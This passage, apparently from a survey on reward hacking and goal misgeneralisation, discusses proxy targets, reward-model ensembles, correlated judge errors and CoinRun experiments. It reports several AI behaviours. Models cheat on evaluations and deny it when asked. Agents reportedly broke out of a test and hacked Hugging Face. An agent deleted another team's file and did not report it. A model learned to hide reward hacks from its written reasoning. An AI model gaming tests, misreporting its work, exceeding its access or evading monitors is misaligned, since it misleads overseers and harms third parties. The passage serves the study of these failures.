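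More recent models still do this. In June 2026, METR (2026) released a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the summary before publication. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It cheated so often that METR's estimate of how long a task it could complete depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the attempts to cheat. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate of cheating.

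Asking the model whether it did the task properly, which is a question about N instead of C, does not reliably solve the problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tried this with five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If a model cheats and denies it, its stated confidence helps little in deciding which of its results a person should review.

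In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) treats this as a prominent case of reward hacking. The proxy was a test score, and maximising it harmed a company unconnected to the test.

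Cheating rates now differ greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison that the AI safety startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
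| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates. Their models are also among the most capable, so a capable model does not necessarily have a high rate. METR tested an earlier OpenAI model in June and used different tests, so comparing the two results does not show how much OpenAI improved in between. The results do suggest that a developer's training choices matter at least as much as the model's general ability.

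Gray Swan also uses a wide definition. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a negative side effect, because the objective left out the other team's interests. Deleting the file and tampering with tests are both specification failures, but a change that stops a model from tampering with its tests may not stop it from deleting another team's file.

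Low-stakes cheating may also be a symptom of a more serious problem. Cawley (2026) reports this concern in connection with the Gray Swan results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic has some evidence for it from an August 2026 study, summarised by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that holds for other models, an error in scoring programming exercises can affect behaviour in settings that are not scored.

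### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning often shows that they are about to take a shortcut. A person or another model can read it and stop the action without relying on a confidence score. But if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the absence of such reasoning becomes another proxy for good behaviour, and the model may learn to take the shortcut while leaving it out of its reasoning.

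Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental case of this. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

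These percentages measure different things, but combining them shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the first 100, compared with 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

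Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without using the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

One small run cannot establish how strong the effect would be in a leading model. However, according to ICLR Blogposts, Baker and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2025, in which models penalised during training for misbehaviour that a monitor detected could develop kinds that it missed. The size of the effect may also depend on how well a model can control what it writes while reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. The ability went unnoticed in Gemini 3.1 Pro at release because no benchmark for it existed yet.

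Even at the start of the run, about one in nine hacks did not appear in the model's reasoning, so someone reading it would have missed them. Reading the reasoning is still far more informative than a confidence score for passing the tests, because a successful hack would raise that score.

### Why it is hard to repair a target by adding rules

The health algorithm needed one change to its target, which the researchers could identify because they had measured health separately. An agent that can act in many ways is harder to correct. Amodei and colleagues considered adding a penalty for changes to the environment, so that nobody would have to list every object a robot might break. But a robot penalized for any departure from the starting state would also resist changes that people make. The penalty could instead be based on how the outcome differs from what would have happened if the robot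 had done nothing. This avoids the problem, but someone then has to define what doing nothing means.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent for its influence over its surroundings. One measure of influence is how precisely the agent's actions determine what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because it has two positions. A simple penalty could also reward a robot for destroying a vase, since the robot would no longer have the option of breaking it later. Each corrected objective is still a proxy, and an agent that maximises it can exploit its errors too.

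"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes making the agent uncertain about its reward function. The agent would have a probability distribution over several reward functions instead of a single one, and would assume that a random change to the world is more likely to be bad than good. It would then have a reason to avoid large effects even if it could predict them perfectly. Uncertainty about the target could therefore help where uncertainty about the prediction does not, provided that the distribution includes something close to what people want. Developers of language models have tried a related idea with ensembles of reward models.

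### How the answers differ from those for changed inputs

For the four background questions, a wrong target is in most respects a worse case than a changed input.

| Question | Changed inputs | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure show on held-out data? | Yes, if the data come from the new setting | Only if somebody measures the wanted outcome separately |
| Does the model lose competence? | Usually | No, and it may become more skilful at earning the score |
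| Does its confidence fall? | Often, but too little, and not if the inputs look the same | There is no reason for it to fall |
| Does the failure shrink as models grow? | In part, especially with broader training data | Not through growth alone, though targeted training can reduce it |

Held-out data can reveal a wrong target only if they measure something other than that target. A hospital that distrusts a pneumonia classifier can find its errors by collecting its own X-rays and diagnoses. But if a hospital had checked the health algorithm against its own cost data, it would have confirmed that the scores predicted cost accurately. To find the problem, it needed data on patients' health, which it had no reason to collect unless it already suspected that cost was the wrong target.

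The last answer is the least settled. Pan and colleagues found that more capable models exploited a fixed, flawed reward more severely, but developers correct the scoring when they find exploits, and more capable models may help them do so. The low rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that this can work for the kinds of exploit that researchers know how to detect. There is no rate for the other kinds, and exploits will be harder to count when a model has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

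## Whether disagreement among evaluators reveals a wrong target

One way to estimate uncertainty about the target itself, rather than only about predictions, is to train several reward models and distrust the answers on which they disagree. This helps against errors that only one model makes, but it cannot reveal errors that all of them share, which are common.

### Learning a score from comparisons

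A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score R, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits the choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(y) − R(y′))))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons.

Developers then search for answers with high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on the scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both methods favour answers that deserve a high score, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

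### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models and compared three rules for turning k scores into one:

- Mean: (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest of the Rᵢ
- Variance-penalised: mean − λ · variance

The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the combined score. The table applies all three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

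| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −2 | 1.6 | −2.0 | −0.02 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The pessimistic rules reject the second answer, which the mean prefers to the decent one. No rule rejects the third.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

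−β · log( average of e^(−Rᵢ/β) )

A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the worst case. The variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β) is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise. For the second answer in the table, whose scores are far from normal, the formula gives −0.43 at β = 1 instead of −0.02. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how wrong the reward models might be. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty, and that five models give a very rough estimate of it.

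Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters so that they would know the true quality of each answer. It labelled the comparisons used to train the much smaller reward models in the ensemble, and later scored the results. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the gain reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, quality eventually fell as n grew under the mean rule, but not under the pessimistic rules. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules still needed a small penalty for diverging from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

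This was a favourable test because the large model supplied both the labels and the final evaluation. The target was therefore right by construction, and the small models had only learned it imperfectly. The reversed labels were also random, so they introduced no consistent bias. Human ratings can contain a consistent bias, such as the approval of flattery behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and every reward model trained on them can learn it.

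### Errors that survive in an ensemble

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged once a system searched for high-scoring answers. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked a different answer first more than half the time.

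Differences in pretraining also made the ensembles more useful. In a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the original model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

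But even the more diverse ensembles left some reward hacking in place. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the raters had shown no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became short and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

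Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a model's answers into regions where all the ensemble's members make the same extrapolation error.

An earlier experiment found that disagreement was a weak guide to error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model and used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. The resulting reward models were no better than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. To find out why, the researchers generated labels from a known model so they could compute the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, although the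 ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model, which is consistent with the later finding that varied pretraining helps.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that model size and initialisation affected the results most. Most earlier work had started from general pretrained models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned for scoring answers. A better starting model can improve the uncertainty estimates on the available preference data, but it can't show whether those preferences are a good target.

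### What averaging removes and disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results by splitting the error of each evaluator, or judge, in two. In the simplest case, judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all judges share, and uⱼ is an error specific to judge j. Suppose that each judge's total error has variance s² and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The shared error then has variance r·s², and each individual error has variance (1 − r)·s².

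Averaging over J judges leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual errors by J. The error of the average score therefore has variance

r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/J = s² · (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

Disagreement is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. Subtracting the average cancels both q and c, so only the individual errors remain:

expected disagreement = s² · (1 − r)(J − 1)/J

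The two quantities add up to s². For judges of a given quality, more disagreement thus means that the average score is more accurate. With five judges and s² = 1:

| Correlation between judges' errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The panel with a correlation of 0.8 has about four times the error variance of the independent panel but only a fifth of its disagreement. Adding judges to the correlated panel hardly reduces its error variance, which cannot fall below r·s². With a hundred judges instead of five, the variance would still be 0.80.

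The table compares panels, but a developer usually wants to know which of a single panel's scores to distrust. If the errors are normally distributed and have the same variance for every answer, the disagreement on an answer is statistically independent of the error in its average score. Disagreement is informative when some answers are harder to judge than others, and this difficulty increases both the evaluators' shared errors and their individual ones.

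A cleverer analysis of the scores cannot recover the shared error either. Suppose all five judges give an answer a 2. Its quality may be 2 and the shared error 0, or its quality may be −1 and the shared error 3. Both cases produce the same scores, so any calculation from the scores gives the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors. The same problem arises when two clinics have identical records but different disease rates.

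### What a search for high scores can exploit

For an answer chosen at random, the errors of the average score should cancel out in the long run. A system that picks the best of K answers favours those with large positive errors. If the error of the average score has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality by an expected amount of at most

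√(2 · v · log K)

apart from any constant error for the whole prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. For the independent panel in the table, this limit is 1.05 with 16 candidates and 1.92 with 10,000. For the panel with a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.16 and 3.93. The limit grows slowly, but it keeps growing as the search gets longer, and the shared part of the error keeps its full weight. It is only an upper bound. For independent normal errors, the largest error among the candidates does grow at this rate, but the chosen answer need not be the one with the largest error.

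In one test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five real reward models chose one answer per problem. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules for 10.8%, and the best single reward model for 7.5%. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean, but only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could detect only large differences between the rules. On average, panels of five chose slightly better than single reward models and overstated the quality of their choices much less.

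### Shared errors across companies and model families

Developers also use general language models as judges, by asking them whether an answer is right. Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

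A model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which is a concern when one model is used to monitor another.

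Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a mixed panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth

9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel.

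All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these, they gave different wrong answers, so a rule that sent disagreements to a person would have caught them. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong answer. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the items they all got wrong were ambiguous, since the people disagreed about many of them too, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

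*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. All 67 models in the pool failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few such problems, but even exact pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three judges can each be wrong half the time, with zero correlation between any two of them, and the rate at which all three are wrong can still vary. It is one case in eight if their errors are fully independent, zero if an even number of them is always wrong, and one case in four if an odd number is always wrong. A developer who wants to know how often a whole panel fails together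 has to count such failures on cases with known answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

One can check whether an answer is unlike those the reward model learned from, rather than whether reward models disagree, because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer as unfamiliar if it contains a token that the training data did not support at that point. The paper's reward model identified the better of two answers 75.9% of the time for familiar answers but only 58.1% for unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar answers became more frequent as reinforcement learning went on. The paper's method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of the others unchanged, so the language model can still move far from its starting point as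 long as its answers stay familiar.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea to best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this poorly for unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They train the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also test it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 512 answers to each question.

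| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The method needs only one reward model, and it can catch errors that an ensemble would share, provided the overrated answers look unusual. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer was also not in the required format, so part of the gain may come from favouring answers in the usual format. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model did so badly that ignoring it gave the best result.

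A penalty on unfamiliar answers does not correct errors in familiar ones. If raters like flattery, the training data will contain flattering answers with high ratings, so the reward model will score such answers highly and the penalty will not lower their scores. The penalty may also rule out good answers because they are unusual.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually worsened results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The language model adds information that the reward model lacks, but it may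 not penalise bad habits that it also rates highly.

### Checking evaluators from outside

An evaluator's unreliability becomes measurable when somebody compares some of its verdicts with better evidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. This gives two rates: the share of right answers that the judge accepts, a, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, b. If the judge accepts a share p of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy θ follows from

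p = a·θ + b·(1 − θ), so θ = (p − b)/(a − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 48% of a model's answers, only 30% of all the model's answers are right. A clinic can use the same calculation to estimate its share of ill patients from a model's alarms.

The correction also needs error bars. If the 30% comes from 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21%, which would put the model's accuracy at about 39%, to 39%, which would put it at about 18%. Most published evaluations don't report such a range. The rates can also differ between kinds of answer, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows separate rates for different groups of outputs. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against true answers for every model it grades, because a judge is more lenient towards models that share its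 mistakes.

Outside evidence is easiest to get where a program can check the result. Baldo and colleagues note that developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have shifted towards rewards of this checkable kind and away from reward models based on preferences, partly because training can then continue for much longer. However, much of what people want from an assistant has no test.

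If a stronger language model supplies the reference scores, its own errors distort the audit. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference score looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If a panel's average score has an error variance of 0.20 and the reference has one of 0.30, the audit will report 0.50. Using two references with unrelated errors removes this distortion, but such references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, which had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, their method for certifying a limit on the panel's error would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to be informative, but they had only 80.

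A check of the judge's error rates also goes out of date when a model trains against that judge. Suppose the judge still accepts 90% of right answers, but training raises the share of wrong answers it accepts from 30% to 60%. If the judge now accepts 78% of all answers, correcting for its errors with the old rates gives an accuracy of 80%, although the true accuracy is 60%. To find the true accuracy, people have to mark a fresh sample of answers.

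## Competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations

The cleaning robot that steered skilfully to the bins instead of the mess had learned the wrong goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can occur even if every score the model received in training was correct.

### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

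In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. By the end of training, the agent collected it about 95% of the time, according to Plaut. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic had also learned the wrong thing, since its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone monitoring these estimates for a warning would have seen them rise as the agent approached the wall at the end of a level, even with no coin there.

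The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

### How this differs from a wrong reward and from lost skill

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. It has two ingredients:

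- A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any further tuning, one can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting can do what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

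One of their examples shows both goal misgeneralisation and an ordinary loss of skill. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, another player visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a player that used a wrong order, it followed that player expertly and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

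Unlike the coin-ignoring agent, which scores poorly on its own training reward, a model trained on the wrong reward scores well on that reward but does badly at what people wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that learned from feedback to convince human evaluators that their answers were correct, without giving more correct answers.

| Failure | Reward in training | Same reward in the new situation | Skill in the new situation |
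|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | High | Low | Lost |
| Wrong reward | High | Often still high | Kept |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Low | Kept |

The failure is easy to see in a game because the reward is low, but after deployment there may be no measure of reward to check.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

If the agent registered that the coin had moved, it could hand over control before running past it. Plaut and his collaborators tested whether uncertainty estimates can trigger such a request. At each step the agent either continues or asks for help, and after a request a mentor plays the rest of the level. The methods included:

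- MaxProb, which asks when the probability of the agent's preferred action falls below a threshold;
- Ensemble, one of the more sophisticated detectors;
- SVDD, which fits a boundary around familiar inputs and came in two versions, one for the screen images and one for the agent's internal values;
- Heuristic, which ignores the situation and asks at every step with a fixed probability q.

In the 2026 results, by Czempin and colleagues, the horizontal axis gives how often the agent asks for help, from never to always. The vertical axis gives the average return and runs from about 8.2 to 9.6. The baseline is an agent that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. If it asks with probability p, its expected return is

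(1 − p) · (return of the agent alone) + p · (return of the mentor)

which is a straight line between the two. If the agent alone earned 8.2 and the mentor 9.6, for example, asking in half of the levels would give 8.9. A method is useful only if it does better than this line at the same rate of asking.

MaxProb and Heuristic did best, but even they had only moderate success. Ensemble and both versions of SVDD did no better than the random baseline. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

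In an earlier round of the experiments, in 2024, asking for help improved performance, but methods based on the agent's internal state tended to ask only after a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin, which makes sense because an agent that learned to run right could ignore the coin without doing worse in training. If so, a detector that reads only the internal state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

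The success of Heuristic is less encouraging than it sounds, because the method is in effect a timer. With q at 1%, the chance that the agent has asked at least once is 18% after 20 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that happens to hit the coin finishes early and rarely asks, while one that misses it keeps playing and almost certainly asks eventually. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall without the coin does no harm in CoinRun. If achieving the wrong goal were harmful, the request would often come too late, and he proposes testing a version of the game in which the agent dies when it achieves the wrong goal.

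### Why more of the same training data cannot settle the goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both in every training situation. Training on another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not help, because each level rewards both goals equally.

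One theorem covers training methods that may return any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, such a method may return an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations, because that agent is also optimal in training. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this failure. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, which can make the failure more or less likely.

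Their main example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the model may learn either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, since both earn a perfect score. The two give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that learned to predict the engineer could put 99% on "correct" for such code, and that confidence would be justified as a forecast of the engineer's verdict. If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the pattern is learnable, only predicting the engineer earns a perfect score, so every fully capable agent will pursue that wrong goal.

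An ensemble might reveal an ambiguous goal if some members learned to seek the coin and others to run right. But Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across several training runs with different random seeds. When the wrong goal is easier to learn, all the members can learn it and share the same error.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

When the training data fit more than one goal, the goal a model learns depends on what is easy for it to learn and on what it learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They trained most of the agents again with another object. They then let each agent choose between two objects, in 276 combinations that included shapes and colours absent from all training.

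The choices were quite consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and converted score differences into choice probabilities with the formula that reward models use for human preferences. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, and a feature that had earned reward in the first stage kept some of its value after the second, even if it no longer affected reward in that stage. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

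Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Its predictions could warn developers about a wrong goal without relying on the agent's uncertainty. But the preferences Brown and Young found may not carry over to other settings. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, preferring a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

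### Training on the levels that separate the goals

The direct remedy is to include training situations in which the two goals call for different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. It was harder to fix in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that had always been in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a larger region around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

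Developers may not know which situations separate the goals, and random sampling may seldom produce them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let a second program look for them. It selects levels where the agent has a high regret, meaning that it falls far short of what was possible there. For a policy π in a level θ, regret is

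G(π; θ) = (best achievable return in θ) − (return of π in θ)

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Ordinary training maximises the average return only approximately, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in nine out of ten mazes after deployment, the same policy can lose up to 0.9 on average.

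Minimax-regret training instead tries to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. The second program would give the corner-seeking policy mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the policy's regret there could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets the worst regret to within 0.01 of the minimum, the agent's average return will be within 0.01 of the best possible for any mix of these levels. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so it can in principle play each level perfectly and the minimum is zero. The guarantee is weaker when the agent has only partial information.

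The method does not require anyone to name the wrong goal in advance, but levels that separate it from the intended goal must be available before deployment, and the reward must be correct in those levels. If all the available mazes have the cheese in the corner, selecting among them will not help. The reward may be wrong in unusual situations, where developers are least likely to have thought through what they want.

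In experiments with small grid mazes, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret, and some agents still pursued the wrong goal. The more advanced of these methods failed less often.

Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the new situations. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent did this in the test levels without any information about reward, and reportedly generalised to the right goal. The test levels can reveal that the coin and the wall are separate, but since they carry no reward, something else has to determine whether people want the agent to reach the coin or the wall.

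### An artificial case in language models

Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is that outsiders seldom know what data a model was trained on, and a situation missing from its post-training may still have appeared in its enormous pretraining dataset.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and gave the sum only after the user had answered. It behaved as if the task was to ask at least one question, a rule that fitted all ten examples.

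In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more dramatic failure. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. At first, the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but it had learned to respond as Alice, who refuses any labelled B.

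A confidence threshold would help little here, because the model now chose Alice with a probability close to 1 and, as Alice, consistently refused questions labelled B. The result was much the same in another version, where the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one. Those wrong answers were harder to notice than refusals because they looked like any other answers.

The researchers explain this by treating the model as a mixture of policies with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ in training, the mixture earns

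w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

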